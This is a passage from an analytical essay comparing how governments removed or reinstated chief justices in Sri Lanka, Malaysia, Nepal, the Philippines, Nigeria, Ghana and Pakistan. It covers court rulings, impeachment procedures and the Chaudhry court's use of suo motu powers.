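The attorney general, Palitha Fernando, appealed against the Court of Appeal's ruling, although he had not been a party to the case and had only assisted the judges at their invitation. Lawyers for two opposition members of the select committee argued that the government should obey a ruling before appealing against it. In June 2013 the Supreme Court rejected this objection, reasoning that other officials' disobedience did not take away the attorney general's right to seek correction of a legal error. Bandaranayake wrote to the court that her removal had no force in law and that she would take no part in the appeal.

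Marsoof wrote the Supreme Court of Sri Lanka's judgment, and the other four judges agreed. He first asked whom the Court of Appeal could control by writ. Article 140 of the constitution lists the judges of lower courts, tribunals, other institutions and "any other person". Read literally, those last words would cover members of parliament. Marsoof applied the rule of *ejusdem generis*, under which general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items before them. The list began with lower courts, so in his view it covered only bodies inferior to the Court of Appeal. Over the years, judges had extended writs to officials and even to private bodies doing public work, but counsel could not show him a case where a court had used one against a body of equal or higher rank. He held that an elected parliament was not inferior to the Court of Appeal.

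Marsoof's next ground was parliamentary privilege. A 1953 Act forbids courts to question proceedings in parliament or its committees. The opposition members' lawyers replied that an ordinary Act could not limit a power the constitution gave to a court. Marsoof answered that Article 67 of the constitution keeps the 1953 Act in force, which in his view made the Act part of the constitution.

Marsoof then overruled the determination of 1 January 2013. He wrote that the earlier bench, by insisting on a law, had in effect deleted the words "or by Standing Orders" from Article 107. He pointed out that another article, on how parliament elects a president in mid-term, mentions only law, so the drafters evidently knew how to require an Act when they wanted one. They had also required the Supreme Court to investigate charges against a president but gave it no such role for judges. Marsoof thought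 this was sensible, since otherwise the judges would be ruling in their own cause.

The argument from the wording is strong, but the one about judges ruling in their own cause is weaker. It is a good reason to keep a chief justice's colleagues from trying the charges, but a much weaker reason to stop them from reviewing whether parliament followed the constitution. It was also an awkward argument for a bench that Peiris had selected. The practical result was extreme, because the Court of Appeal, which had never ruled on Bandaranayake's complaints of bias and unfair procedure, could now not rule on such complaints from any judge, however badly a committee behaved.

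J.C. Weliamuna, who had represented one of the opposition members, denied that the judgment validated the impeachment. Bastians (2014), in *Supreme Court overrules Appeals Court writ against CJ impeachment*, quotes him as saying that "what is material is the time of impeachment", when both courts' rulings against the committee were still in force. He was right that the government had defied the courts, but his legal argument is less secure, because a court that overrules an earlier decision normally treats it as having been wrong all along.

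He had a better argument. The appeal concerned only the Court of Appeal's jurisdiction, so the five judges did not need to decide whether anyone had proved misbehaviour or whether parliament had properly asked the president to remove Bandaranayake. Peiris's future would depend on the second question.

On 24 March the same five judges dismissed the remaining challenges, including one by the Bar Association, on preliminary objections. The Centre for Policy Alternatives had already withdrawn its case because of the choice of judges. Colombo Telegraph's *5 Judge Bench Selected By De Facto CJ Mohan Pieris* (2014) reports that the bench called the withdrawal an abuse of process because the centre had sued in the public interest.

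### Two letters

Rajapaksa lost the presidential election of 8 January 2015 to his former minister Maithripala Sirisena, whose manifesto had promised to reinstate Bandaranayake. Peiris was also under pressure to leave because of where he had been on election night. Daily FT's *Justice triumphs!* (2015) reports that he was at Rajapaksa's official residence and that detectives questioned him about an alleged discussion there of holding on to power by force.

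The new government tried for about two weeks to negotiate Peiris's exit. He first said he would stay until he turned 65 in August 2016, then that he would go in August 2015. The justice minister claimed that the government had offered Peiris a diplomatic post in Rome. In the end Peiris refused to resign.

On 28 January 2015 Sirisena wrote to Mohan Peiris that his appointment as chief justice was void, and sent Bandaranayake a copy, asking her to resume her duties. Sirisena's reasoning rested on a mistake in the impeachment vote. Parliament should have voted on an address asking the president to remove her, but the governing coalition had instead put the original November motion on the agenda, which listed fourteen charges and sought a select committee to investigate them. Sumanthiran, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that if the house passed it, the next step would be to appoint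 another committee. The speaker suspended the sitting and, about half an hour later, ruled that the motion was sufficient.

According to Sirisena, parliament had therefore never asked for Bandaranayake's removal, which meant that Rajapaksa had no power to remove her, there was no vacancy, and Peiris had never been chief justice.

Bandaranayake returned to her chambers that afternoon and retired the next day, writing that she could not function in the office under the circumstances. On 30 January K. Sripavan, the court's most senior judge, took his oath as the 44th chief justice. Bandaranayake had been the 43rd, so the official count excluded Peiris.

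### Repair or a second removal?

Peiris called his own departure unconstitutional. In a statement reproduced in Ada Derana's *Mohan Peiris says his removal as CJ was ‘unlawful’* (2015), he argued that only the Article 107 procedure could remove him and that the president had taken over parliament's power. He also noted that Sirisena had voted to remove Bandaranayake, and that Rajitha Senaratne, by then the new cabinet's spokesman, had sat on the committee that found her guilty.

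If Peiris was chief justice, he was right about the procedure. Marsoof's judgment had called Article 107 the "only method of removal", quoting the Supreme Court of Sri Lanka's *Victor Ivan and Others v. Hon. Sarath N. Silva and Others* (2001). That case concerned Silva's appointment, and Bandaranayake was one of the five judges. But if parliament had not passed a proper address for Bandaranayake's removal, her removal was void and Peiris had no office to be removed from.

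There is a respectable case that it had not. The opposition raised the defect before the vote, so Sirisena's lawyers did not invent it afterwards, and strict formalities protect judges only if someone enforces them. But all the members present knew what they were voting on. Although he was only summarising the background, Marsoof had also written for the Supreme Court that the November motion was a notice of "a resolution for the removal" of the chief justice, and that the January vote "paved the way" for an address.

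A court should have settled this. The president could have referred the question to the Supreme Court and asked for a bench of all the judges except Peiris. If Peiris had insisted on choosing the bench again, he would have strengthened the case for impeaching him. Bastians, who had no sympathy for Peiris, thought that impeachment might have been the sounder course and that there were solid grounds for it. But impeachment would have been slow, and Rajapaksa's old coalition still held most of the seats in parliament. Sirisena's government faced an election and feared what a court under Peiris might do to its reforms and to corruption cases against the previous government.

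Those fears are understandable, but they concerned how a judge would rule, as had those of Rajapaksa and Musharraf. Sirisena later added that Peiris had come to him several times promising judgments to his liking. If that is true, it was serious misconduct and a good reason for an inquiry, where Peiris could have responded. Instead, the president decided a disputed point of law in his own favour, and Peiris was out of office the same day. Gulf Times' *Sirisena reinstates sacked chief justice* reports that the president acted with what state television called "special cabinet approval".

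It was therefore a second removal by executive decision, though with a better legal excuse than the first. Sirisena also gained less from it than he might have, because he gave the post to the most senior judge. In Pakistan in July 2009, Chaudhry's court had applied the same theory, that there had never been a vacancy to fill, first to Dogar, who had already retired, and then to the judges appointed on his advice. Despite its faults, that case at least had a hearing and a reasoned judgment.

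The return repaired some things for Bandaranayake herself. The government had stripped her of her pension and benefits, and her supporters wanted her to leave with both intact. It did little for anyone who had lost a case under Peiris, because Article 119(2) of the constitution kept those judgments valid, as her former counsel Saliya Pieris explained in Ada Derana's *Removal of Shirani was void from the beginning*. It also did not clear her name. JURIST's *Impeached Sri Lanka chief justice reinstated* (2015) notes that she had also faced corruption charges, which she denied. Sirisena's reasons were purely procedural and did not address those charges, her husband's prosecution or the flat.

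### What the reforms left alone

Sri Lanka has since made three changes to how it appoints chief justices. The 19th Amendment brought back the Constitutional Council in 2015. The 20th abolished it in 2020, under President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, another of Mahinda's brothers, and the 21st restored it in 2022. None of these amendments changed the rule in Article 107 that lets parliament investigate a judge under its own standing orders, and after Marsoof's judgment no court ruling required parliament to pass a law for such investigations. A coalition with 113 votes would still need the council to accept its choice of successor, which is a real obstacle, but only after the chief justice has been removed.

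Peiris's career recovered. In January 2021 Gotabaya Rajapaksa appointed him Sri Lanka's ambassador to the United Nations.

### Why Pakistan's campaign won more

Chaudhry returned to office in March 2009 with more than four years left before he turned 65. Bandaranayake was 56 when she returned and could have served until 2023, so age did not force her out. Part of the explanation is that Pakistan's lawyers wanted Chaudhry back at work, while sections of the Sri Lankan profession, according to Bastians, wanted Bandaranayake to have a "dignified exit". Bastians adds that few lawyers would have publicly called her the most upstanding of judges. Chaudhry had also taken up thousands of human rights complaints, whereas many people remembered Bandaranayake for approving the 18th Amendment.

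During Bandaranayake's two years out of office, Sri Lanka's bar elected an opponent of the impeachment, Upul Jayasuriya, as its president by a wide margin and invited her to its convocation as chief guest. But while Pakistan's lawyers had walked out of the courts and given up their fees, resistance in court faded quickly in Colombo. Petitioners withdrew seven cases against the select committee on the day of Peiris's appointment, according to Ada Derana's *Seven petitions against the PSC report withdrawn from Appeals Court* (2013). Four months after the removal, the issue seemed to have "receded from the public square", as the Centre for Policy Alternatives put it in Colombo Telegraph's *CPA Policy Briefing*.

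Fear may explain some of this. According to a summary by the Dutch judges' group Rechters voor Rechters, the International Bar Association's investigators found a systematic effort to intimidate and discredit lawyers who defended rights. In Pakistan, however, the lawyers' campaign continued even after Musharraf jailed thousands of lawyers and dozens of people died in Karachi. Intimidation probably works better when fewer people are resisting and the government looks likely to last.

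Rajapaksa's government looked likely to last. Its army had defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, ending a long civil war, and voters had re-elected him the next year. His coalition dominated both parliament and the provincial councils. The opposition could not agree on tactics, with one party's alliance boycotting the impeachment debate while the others stayed to vote against the motion. In Pakistan, by contrast, Musharraf needed the courts to approve another term, and Zardari faced a strong rival in Nawaz Sharif.

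The way each government acted mattered too. A general in uniform telling a judge to resign was easy to understand. Rajapaksa's allies used an elected parliament and a procedure in the constitution, and even Bastians calls the flaw that eventually undid their work "technical, legalistic and difficult to comprehend". They also removed only one judge, and Bandaranayake's colleagues went on sitting under Peiris. In Pakistan, 61 judges lost their posts over Musharraf's oath in November 2007, which gave the country's lawyers a whole bench to campaign for.

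Both chief justices owed their return partly to a split among politicians. Sharif broke with Zardari in 2008, and Sirisena left Rajapaksa's government late in 2014 to run against him. Bastians writes that lawyers contributed to Rajapaksa's defeat, and takes this as proof that the impeachment had not been forgotten. Some lawyers did work hard on Sirisena's campaign, but nobody has shown that the impeachment decided the election.

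Chaudhry's first return, in July 2007, did not require such a split. Musharraf obeyed the ruling of thirteen judges, at least for a few months. Sri Lanka's judges ruled for their chief justice twice in the first week of January 2013, but the governing coalition ignored them and won the vote with 42 more votes than it needed. It is hard to separate the causes with only two countries to compare, but I think how secure each government was mattered most, because it determined how much the government risked by defying a court.

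## Removals in other countries, from Malaysia in 1988 to Ghana in 2025

In Pakistan and Sri Lanka, judges ruled for the chief justice, and the result depended on whether the government would obey. Governments elsewhere have sometimes avoided that problem by suspending the judges who objected or by winning the courts' approval for the removal. Each of the five cases below used a different procedure.

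| Chief justice | What stopped the judge from sitting | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salleh Abas, Malaysia, 1988 | Suspension by the king at the prime minister's request | Tribunal of six | Removed |
| Sushila Karki, Nepal, 2017 | The filing of an impeachment motion | Nobody, as its sponsors withdrew it | Returned, then retired on time |
| Maria Lourdes Sereno, Philippines, 2018 | Leave taken under pressure from colleagues | Her own court, 8–6 | Appointment declared void |
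| Walter Onnoghen, Nigeria, 2019 | Suspension by the president on a tribunal's order | The same tribunal | Resigned, then convicted; conviction later set aside |
| Gertrude Torkornoo, Ghana, 2025 | Suspension by the president on a council's advice | Committee of five | Removed |

### Malaysia: suspending the judges who objected

In 1988 Malaysia's chief justice, then called the Lord President, was Salleh Abas, and the courts were hearing a case that threatened the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. Mahathir had kept the leadership of the ruling party, UMNO, by only 43 votes, and members of the losing side sued because unregistered branches had taken part. In February 1988 a High Court judge agreed that the branches were unregistered but ruled that they made the whole party an unlawful society, an outcome neither side wanted. The challengers, known as the UMNO 11, appealed, and Salleh scheduled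 a hearing before nine judges for 13 June. Aliran's *1988 judicial crisis, Part 5*, by the former Supreme Court judge George Seah, describes the appeal as one that could have determined who was the legitimate prime minister.

About two weeks before the hearing, the king suspended Salleh at Mahathir's request. The constitution allowed this while a tribunal of at least five serving or former judges considered whether to remove him. The charges concerned some of his speeches and a letter he had sent the king on behalf of the judges to complain about Mahathir's attacks on the courts.

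Abdul Hamid Omar, the acting Lord President, chaired the tribunal. He had attended the meeting where the judges agreed to send the letter, and he would probably get Salleh's job if the tribunal found against Salleh. The constitution made the most senior member the chair, but the government did not have to appoint Hamid to the tribunal. Salleh refused to appear before it.

On 2 July five Supreme Court judges, including Seah, ordered the tribunal not to submit its report. According to Malaysiakini's *What happened during 1988 judicial crisis?*, Salleh's lawyers could not get into the parliament building, where the tribunal was sitting, to deliver the order until the judges asked the police to help. Within days the king had suspended all five judges. Salleh lost his office in August, and a second tribunal later removed Seah and one of the others. Also in August, the Supreme Court, with Hamid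 presiding, dismissed the UMNO appeal. Hamid became Lord President in November.

The case doesn't depend on the word of Seah, who had every reason to be bitter. Salleh was suspended just before a hearing that could have ended Mahathir's career, and the judge who replaced him on that case had also judged him. For years the tribunals' verdicts were used as a reason not to review the removals. Salleh complained that a minister refused a review partly because the king and the government had accepted the verdicts. The Panel of Eminent Persons (2008), chaired by a former chief justice of India, reviewed the removals twenty years later. *Eminent panel finds sacking of Salleh Abas and two others “unjustified”* (Surin, 2008) reported its finding that the removal of Salleh and the two other judges was unjustified. The panel had no power to reinstate anyone, and one of its sponsors, the Malaysian Bar,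 had opposed the removals from the start.

### Nepal: suspension by filing a motion

Nepal's 2015 constitution let a quarter of the members of parliament file an impeachment motion against the chief justice, who was then immediately suspended. Removal required the votes of two-thirds of the members. On 30 April 2017, 249 members from the two main governing parties filed a motion against Sushila Karki, the first woman to hold the office. They accused her of biased rulings and of interfering in the government's business. Her court had recently overturned the government's choice of police chief because the government had passed over a more senior officer, and a challenge to its next choice was pending.

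The sponsors did not have two-thirds of parliament, and the largest opposition party was against them. But they did not need to win a vote, because Karki was due to retire in early June and would never return to the bench if the motion stayed pending for five weeks.

On 5 May a Supreme Court judge, Cholendra Shumsher Rana, ordered parliament to stop the proceedings and let Karki return to work. The government obeyed. One party had already left the coalition over the motion and a deputy prime minister had resigned, so defying the court would have been politically damaging. The sponsors withdrew the motion just before Karki retired.

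Parliament left the rule in place, and Rana himself was later suspended under it. In February 2022, when he was chief justice, 98 members of parliament filed a motion against him. Fellow judges and lawyers had been demanding his resignation for months, so the case for an inquiry was much stronger than it had been against Karki. But parliament never voted on the charges, and Rana stayed suspended until he retired that December.

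### The Philippines: a court removes its own chief justice

Under the Philippine constitution, the House of Representatives can impeach Supreme Court judges and the Senate tries them, with a two-thirds vote needed to convict. The Senate removed Chief Justice Renato Corona this way in 2012. His successor, Maria Lourdes Sereno, later angered President Rodrigo Duterte by questioning his public list of judges he linked to drugs and by dissenting when the court upheld his declaration of martial law in the south.

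In March 2018, while a House committee was considering impeachment, the government's chief lawyer, Jose Calida, asked the Supreme Court to remove Chief Justice Sereno by quo warranto, an old action that tests whether someone has a legal right to an office. Calida argued that Sereno had never validly become chief justice because she had not filed all the yearly statements of assets that the law required of her when she was a university teacher. He said she therefore lacked the "proven integrity" that the constitution demands of a judge. When he filed, Sereno had already gone on leave under pressure from most of her colleagues.

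On 11 May the judges accepted this argument by eight votes to six. The constitution provides that judges "may be removed" by impeachment, and the majority read "may" as leaving room for other methods. They also distinguished removing a judge for misconduct from finding that the person never qualified. The rules of court gave a challenger one year to bring such a case, and Sereno had been in office for more than five. The majority held that the limit did not bind the state.

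The distinction between removal and disqualification makes sense when an appointee turns out to be a foreign citizen, but it is much less convincing when the missing qualification is integrity, because almost any old misconduct can then become a defect in the appointment. The body that vets candidates also knew in 2012 that Sereno's statements were incomplete and shortlisted her anyway. Antonio Carpio, the acting chief justice, thought that her failure to file was a serious offence but that only Congress could remove her for it. He dissented, although he was next in seniority.

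While the case was pending, Duterte publicly called himself Sereno's enemy and demanded that she leave the court. She asked six of the judges to step aside, most of them because they had testified at the House hearings, but they stayed. Duterte later appointed four chief justices, all from the majority of eight. That doesn't prove a bargain, since he had a limited number of senior judges to choose from, but the judges who voted to remove Sereno were eligible to replace her.

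### Nigeria: an order made without hearing the judge

In January 2019, about a month before a presidential election, the Nigerian government charged Chief Justice Walter Onnoghen with failing to declare several bank accounts. It brought the case before the Code of Conduct Tribunal, which tries officials accused of breaking the rules on assets. The charges came within days of a complaint by a group run by a former aide to President Muhammadu Buhari.

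On 23 January the tribunal ordered Onnoghen to step aside, granting a government application that he had no chance to answer. The next day the Court of Appeal told the tribunal to pause its proceedings, but on 25 January Buhari suspended Onnoghen and swore in Ibrahim Tanko Muhammad as acting chief justice. The constitution provided for removal through an address backed by two-thirds of the Senate, a majority Buhari's party did not have.

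The Supreme Court hears the final appeal in any dispute over a presidential election, so Buhari had an interest in who led it. He also came unusually close to stating a retaliatory motive when he announced the suspension, complaining that the court under Onnoghen kept using technicalities to free people accused of corruption. Muhammad presided that October when the court unanimously rejected the challenge to Buhari's re-election. Buhari had won by almost four million votes, so another bench might well have done the same.

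The charge had some basis, however, as Onnoghen had admitted leaving accounts out and said he had forgotten them. He resigned in April 2019, after the council that disciplines judges recommended his retirement, and the tribunal convicted him two weeks later. In May the Court of Appeal held that the order of 23 January had denied him a fair hearing, but he had already left office. In November 2024 the same court set aside the conviction as part of a settlement with the government, which restored his money and his record. No court established whether the omissions were innocent.

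### Ghana: a removal within the constitution

Ghana is harder to judge because the president followed the procedure for removing a chief justice and won in every court that heard a challenge. Gertrude Torkornoo became chief justice in June 2023 under President Nana Akufo-Addo. The opposition National Democratic Congress (NDC) already distrusted the Supreme Court. The Institute for Security Studies' *Ghana’s judiciary must act fast to regain public trust* reports that critics nicknamed the court the "Unanimous FC", like a football club, to suggest that it always sided with the government. The paper also reports that the NDC's presidential candidate, John Mahama, ruled out taking an election dispute to the court because he did not expect justice.

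The most divisive ruling came in November 2024, a month before the election. The speaker of parliament had declared four seats vacant because their holders planned to run under a different affiliation, which would have given the NDC a majority. The court overturned the speaker's decision by five votes to two, with Torkornoo in the majority, according to JURIST's *Why Ghana’s Supreme Court overruled a decision to declare 4 seats* (2024). Mahama won the election and took office in January 2025. By March he had received three petitions for Torkornoo's removal.

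Under Article 146 of Ghana's constitution, the president consults the Council of State, an advisory body, on whether a petition shows a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to investigate. If it does, he appoints a committee of two Supreme Court judges and three people who are not lawyers. He may suspend the chief justice on the council's advice. The committee hears the case in private, and the president must follow its recommendation.

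Torkornoo asked for the petitions, received them and had ten days to respond. On 22 April Mahama found a prima facie case on all three, appointed the committee and suspended her.

The Ghana Bar Association called the suspension unconstitutional, as the Commonwealth Lawyers Association (2025) reported. In August the Bar Council of England and Wales and the Commonwealth Lawyers Association demanded her reinstatement in their *Statement on the suspension of the Chief Justice of Ghana* (2025). They quoted the article's grounds for removal but not the clause allowing suspension. Ghana's attorney general, Dominic Ayine, rightly accused the two bodies of not having read the relevant law, in a reply printed in Graphic Online's *AG Ayine rejects bar council and lawyers call* (2025). Musharraf had no such suspension clause to rely on in Pakistan in 2007.

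Their complaints about the hearing were stronger. They objected that the committee let petitioners send witnesses instead of answering questions themselves and did not treat her lawyer with proper respect. Ayine answered that two of her fellow judges were unlikely to deny her a fair hearing. He also pointed out that the president, like everyone else, could not know what happened in private sessions, but that means the president could not vouch for the hearing's fairness either.

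### The charges against Torkornoo

The committee reported on only one petition, from a private citizen named Daniel Ofori. Mahama removed her on 1 September 2025, and his spokesman said the reasons would stay private. A letter quoting the committee's findings leaked within days. GhanaWeb could not authenticate the letter but noted that the presidency had not denied it (*FULL TEXT*, 2025).

According to the letter, Torkornoo charged the Judicial Service for travel on two holidays in September 2023, one to Tanzania with her husband and one to the United States with her daughter. The Service also paid both relatives a daily allowance. The committee called this "avoidable and reckless dissipation of public funds". Dubawa's *From petition to removal tracing events behind Gertrude Torkornoo’s dismissal* gives the sum in Ofori's petition as 261,890 cedis, a little over $20,000 at the time. The committee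 also found that she had abused her discretion in transferring a Mr Baiden. *Key Findings and Reasons Behind Gertrude Torkornoo's Removal as Chief Justice* lists interference in judicial appointments as a third ground.

Torkornoo denied wrongdoing and had argued that the judiciary's travel policy let a chief justice take a companion on holiday. The committee replied that neither law nor policy could justify the spending. If the letter is accurate, she did something a chief justice should not do, and the charge is more concrete than any in Malaysia or Nepal. It is less clear that her conduct called for removal rather than repayment. That depends on what the policy permitted and what earlier chief justices had claimed, and the public has not seen the full report.

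The committee's membership gives mixed evidence of bias. Torkornoo objected to its chairman, Gabriel Pwamang, because he had ruled in Ofori's favour in earlier cases, and to the other judge, Samuel Adibu-Asiedu, because he had sat on a panel hearing a challenge to the same removal process. But Adibu-Asiedu had also voted with her on the vacant seats, which made him an unlikely choice for a president who wanted a hostile judge. A third member, Daniel Domelevo, was a former auditor general whom the previous president had forced out. The Supreme Court took three years to rule his ouster unlawful, and by then he had retired. He had some reason to resent both the previous government and the court, though most of that delay came before Torkornoo became chief justice.

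### What the courts decided

Torkornoo and her supporters tried repeatedly to stop the inquiry. Vincent Assafuah, an opposition member of parliament, lost his challenge on 6 May 2025, by three votes to two according to MyJoyOnline. Judges unanimously rejected Torkornoo's own application, the fifth, on 28 May. In the Supreme Court of Ghana's *Her Ladyship Justice Gertrude v. The Attorney-General and 4 Ors* (2025), Justice Tanko Amadu said that courts should stop a constitutional process only if there is a clear breach and the challenger is very likely to win the case. He dismissed her claims of a political plot as speculation.

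That high threshold is reasonable, since any official facing an inquiry would like a court to freeze it. But the court did not decide the underlying constitutional questions until ten months after Torkornoo's removal. The acting chief justice, Paul Baffoe-Bonnie, also presided on 28 May, although a ruling for Torkornoo could have returned her to the post he was filling. Mahama made him chief justice that November.

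Torkornoo had meanwhile gone to the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), asking for reinstatement and $10 million. In an interim ruling it found that she had an arguable case but refused urgent relief, partly because she had waited nearly three months to ask for it. On 24 June 2026 it dismissed all her claims. Modern Ghana's *Full reasons ECOWAS Court dismissed Justice Torkonoo's case against Ghana* sets out its reasoning:

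- Her right to a fair hearing began with the committee. The president's earlier finding was only a filter, so he did not have to give reasons for it.
- The committee's records did not support her claim that it had kept her and her lawyers from taking part fully.
- The two judges' earlier cases did not establish bias.
- Searching her and holding the hearings at a guarded lodge were proportionate security measures.
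- She was entitled to the committee's report but had not shown that she had asked for it.
- Weighing the committee's evidence again was a matter for Ghana's courts.

The court also rejected her argument that she was still an ordinary Supreme Court judge. It reasoned that her seat on the Supreme Court came from her office as chief justice, according to *ECOWAS Court dismisses claims by Ghana's former Chief Justice* (Anku, 2026). This is an odd reason, because she had joined that court in 2019, more than three years before she became chief justice. A simpler ground would have been that misbehaviour serious enough to disqualify a chief justice disqualifies any judge.

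The next day a Ghanaian lawyer, Kwesi Botchwey Jr, argued that the ruling left open the main question of whether Ghana had followed its own constitution. In Modern Ghana's *ECOWAS Court did not rule on constitutionality of Torkonoo's removal*, he pointed out that Torkonoo had brought a human rights case to the regional court, not a constitutional one. He also thought the removal was "grounded in politics, and not law". He was right about the limits of the ruling, but Ghana's Supreme Court answered the constitutional question a week later.

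On 2 July 2026, Ghana's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed four suits, which it had combined into two (Rainbow Radio, *Supreme Court dismisses challenges to former Chief Justice’s removal*, 2026). Assafuah had argued that the president had to hear from the chief justice before consulting the Council of State. *Why the Supreme Court upheld process for Torkornoo’s removal* (Arthur, 2026) explains that the judges compared the president's finding to a criminal judge's ruling that there is a case to answer, which does not decide guilt. The full hearing comes later, before the committee.

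The comparison is reasonable on the question of guilt, but it leaves out the suspension that the president's finding also made possible. The suspension kept Torkornoo off the bench for more than four months before anyone found that she had done anything wrong, though she did at least get to answer the petitions in writing before she was suspended.

Another plaintiff, Theodore Atta-Quartey, argued that nobody could use Article 146 until the government had published detailed rules for it. The judges held that the article can be used without them, since otherwise a chief justice guilty of grave misbehaviour could stay in office simply for lack of rules. They agreed that the procedure lacked detail but left it to parliament to improve.

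Mahama had appointed four of the seven judges in 2025. The Institute for Security Studies cites research finding that judges in Ghana tend to side with the party that appointed them. But Akufo-Addo had appointed the other three, and they agreed with Mahama's appointees. One of the three was Amadu, who wrote the judgment and had dissented from Torkornoo's side on the vacant seats.

### Was Ghana's removal retaliatory?

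The opposition in parliament called the suspension a "judicial coup" and, according to Citinewsroom (2025), alleged that Mahama had promised in 2023 to fill the courts with sympathetic judges. The signs of retaliatory removal are weaker than in the other four countries. No ruling came immediately before the petitions, and nobody has identified a pending case that Mahama needed her removed to win. But the government had changed. Shortly before leaving office, Akufo-Addo had rejected a different petition for her removal at the same early stage where Mahama let three go forward. The allegations differed, so both presidents may have been right, but when removal depends on that stage, a chief justice is safest under the president who appointed her.

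The most defensible view is that Ghana probably followed its constitution and Torkornoo may have deserved some punishment, but that nobody outside the committee can tell whether her punishment was proportionate. Mahama decided that there was a case, chose the people who would hear it (in consultation with the council) and nominated her successor. He could have taken these steps whether his motives were honest or vindictive.

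### What varies and what recurs

Judges decided some cases, politicians others, and a committee with a lay majority another, but none of these arrangements was a reliable safeguard. Judges made up both Malaysia's tribunal and the court that removed Sereno. Whether the people deciding stood to gain mattered more. Hamid took over the job of the man he judged, and several of Sereno's colleagues later held her post.

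The charges have changed over time. Malaysia's government accused Salleh over a letter and some speeches, which made the political motive easy to see. More recent charges have often concerned money, and Corona, Bandaranayake, Sereno and Onnoghen all faced charges about their asset declarations. Such charges suit a government because many officials' forms contain a mistake, the records last for years, and the government can choose when to check them. They are also sometimes true, which makes the judge harder to defend. Some rulers still remove chief justices without a charge. In May 2025 South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, dismissed Chief Justice Chan Reec Madut by decree.

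These cases are all disputed, so they cannot show how often removals are retaliatory, but they suggest that much depends on the first few weeks. All five chief justices stopped sitting before anyone had ruled against them, and only Karki returned. As with Chaudhry in 2007, another judge halted the proceedings while she still held office, and the government obeyed. In Malaysia the king suspended all five judges who issued a similar order, and two of them lost their seats. Nigeria's president went ahead despite a court order to pause, and Ghana's judges declined to order a pause.

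## Pakistan, 2009 to 2026: from removing judges to redesigning the courts

After Chaudhry's reinstatement in March 2009, no government managed to remove a chief justice of Pakistan. He served until he reached retirement age in December 2013, and the next five chief justices also completed their terms, as Maryam Khan's *Empowerment without Accountability?* (2019) notes. In 2024 and again in 2025, parliament amended the constitution to change who chose the senior judges and which court heard constitutional cases. The Supreme Court's judges kept their posts but no longer heard most of the cases that might worry a government.

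### The restored Chaudhry court

The Supreme Court used its suo motu power to open only two cases in 2008, under Dogar, and 26 in 2009, according to *A Government of Judges* (Qazi 2018), a study of more than 1,500 of the court's orders. The court had opened at least as many in 2007, and the yearly total had fallen to 15 by 2013. But the judges were issuing far more orders, with 338 in Qazi's sample in 2013 compared with 60 in 2009. They seem to have kept cases open for long periods and used them to supervise officials.

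The public also sent cases to the court. The International Commission of Jurists' *Authority without accountability* (2013) cites press reports that people filed 450 human rights petitions in 2004, and more than 90,000 between April 2010 and December 2011. No court could hear that many, so the judges had to choose, and they published no criteria for doing so. They took up the case of a member of parliament who had slapped a polling officer, and another about rude treatment of expatriate Pakistanis at airports. They did nothing when an anti-terrorism court sentenced six labour leaders to ten years in prison over a wage protest.

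The court's most dramatic act was to remove a prime minister. In December 2009 it struck down the National Reconciliation Ordinance and told the government to undo the amnesty's effects, including Pakistan's withdrawal from a money-laundering case in Switzerland against Zardari, who was by then president. Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani refused to write the letter that would have helped revive this prosecution of his own party's leader. He had a fair argument that the constitution protected a sitting president from prosecution, but Zardari never formally claimed immunity before the court, as Cheema (2016) points out in *The "Chaudhry Court"*.

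In April 2012 seven judges convicted Gilani of contempt and sentenced him to detention until the court rose, which took about 37 seconds, according to Dawn. The constitution disqualifies members of parliament convicted of certain offences against the judiciary, but the speaker of the National Assembly declined to act against him. Several opposition politicians, including Imran Khan, challenged that decision. On 19 June a three-judge bench, headed by Chaudhry according to The Express Tribune's *Speaker's ruling* (2012), held that Gilani had lost his seat and office on the day of his conviction. His successor, Raja Pervaiz Ashraf, eventually wrote the letter. Cheema thinks the ease with which the dispute then ended reflected badly on both sides.

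The contempt conviction is defensible because Gilani had plainly disobeyed the court, but the disqualification is harder to defend. The chief justice had chosen to sit on the three-judge bench that overrode the speaker and dismissed an elected prime minister in a dispute over the judges' own authority.

### A chief justice nobody could check

Maryam Khan argues that the lawyers' campaign made judges powerful without making them accountable, and much of what Chaudhry's court did supports her. In 2010 parliament gave one of its committees a veto over new judges. The Supreme Court asked for changes and got most of them, then ruled that courts could overturn the committee's rejections anyway. The appointments commission's own rules allowed only the chief justice to nominate judges. When parliament softened the law on contempt in July 2012, the judges struck the new law down within a month. They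 also backed their registrar's refusal to answer a parliamentary committee's questions about the court's spending.

The Supreme Judicial Council could still, in theory, have recommended Chaudhry's removal, since the 2007 judgment had left that power intact. But the council was largely dormant, and 90 per cent of the lawyers who answered Maryam Khan's survey wanted it working again.

In 2012 a property tycoon, Malik Riaz, said he had given money to Chaudhry's son Arsalan, the subject of most of Musharraf's charges in 2007, to influence cases before the chief justice. Chaudhry himself opened a suo motu case. Over the next six months the court changed its position at least three times, and finally decided that this was a private matter between two men and not one of public importance. Riaz admitted to the court that the money had got him nothing from the chief justice, which counts in Chaudhry's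 favour, but the court still dealt poorly with an accusation of bribery involving a judge's family.

Cheema offers the fullest defence of the court. He rejects the usual charge of "judicial activism" because the term assumes that law, politics and policy are separate. He argues that a supreme court that reviews what governments do is always political, and that complaints about activism tend to protect elites from scrutiny. Most of the suo motu cases concerned ordinary failures of government. By one count he cites, 38 per cent were about official inefficiency, 34 per cent about abuse of power and 11 per cent about corruption.

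Others credit the court with more specific achievements. The International Commission of Jurists praised Chaudhry for "closing the door to military rule", and his court traced some of the people the security agencies had made disappear, though it held nobody responsible. Qazi's figures suggest that the judges were less powerful than they looked. Officials often ignored their orders. Of 31 finished cases in which the judges had recorded disobedience, only 17 ended with the court noting some compliance or progress.

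Cheema is probably right about the word "activism", but the complaint about accountability does not depend on that word. The chief justice had great influence over which cases the court took, who heard them and who joined the bench, and nobody outside the judiciary could examine how he used it. Published criteria for choosing cases and a working disciplinary council would have addressed much of this complaint without letting a government sack him.

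Chaudhry's successors continued to open cases suo motu. Chief Justice Saqib Nisar reportedly opened 34 in 2017, more than Chaudhry did in any year. That year the court also disqualified Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, whose supporters had marched for Chaudhry in 2009. The court had by then removed prime ministers from both of the parties that would later amend the constitution.

### The reference against Justice Isa

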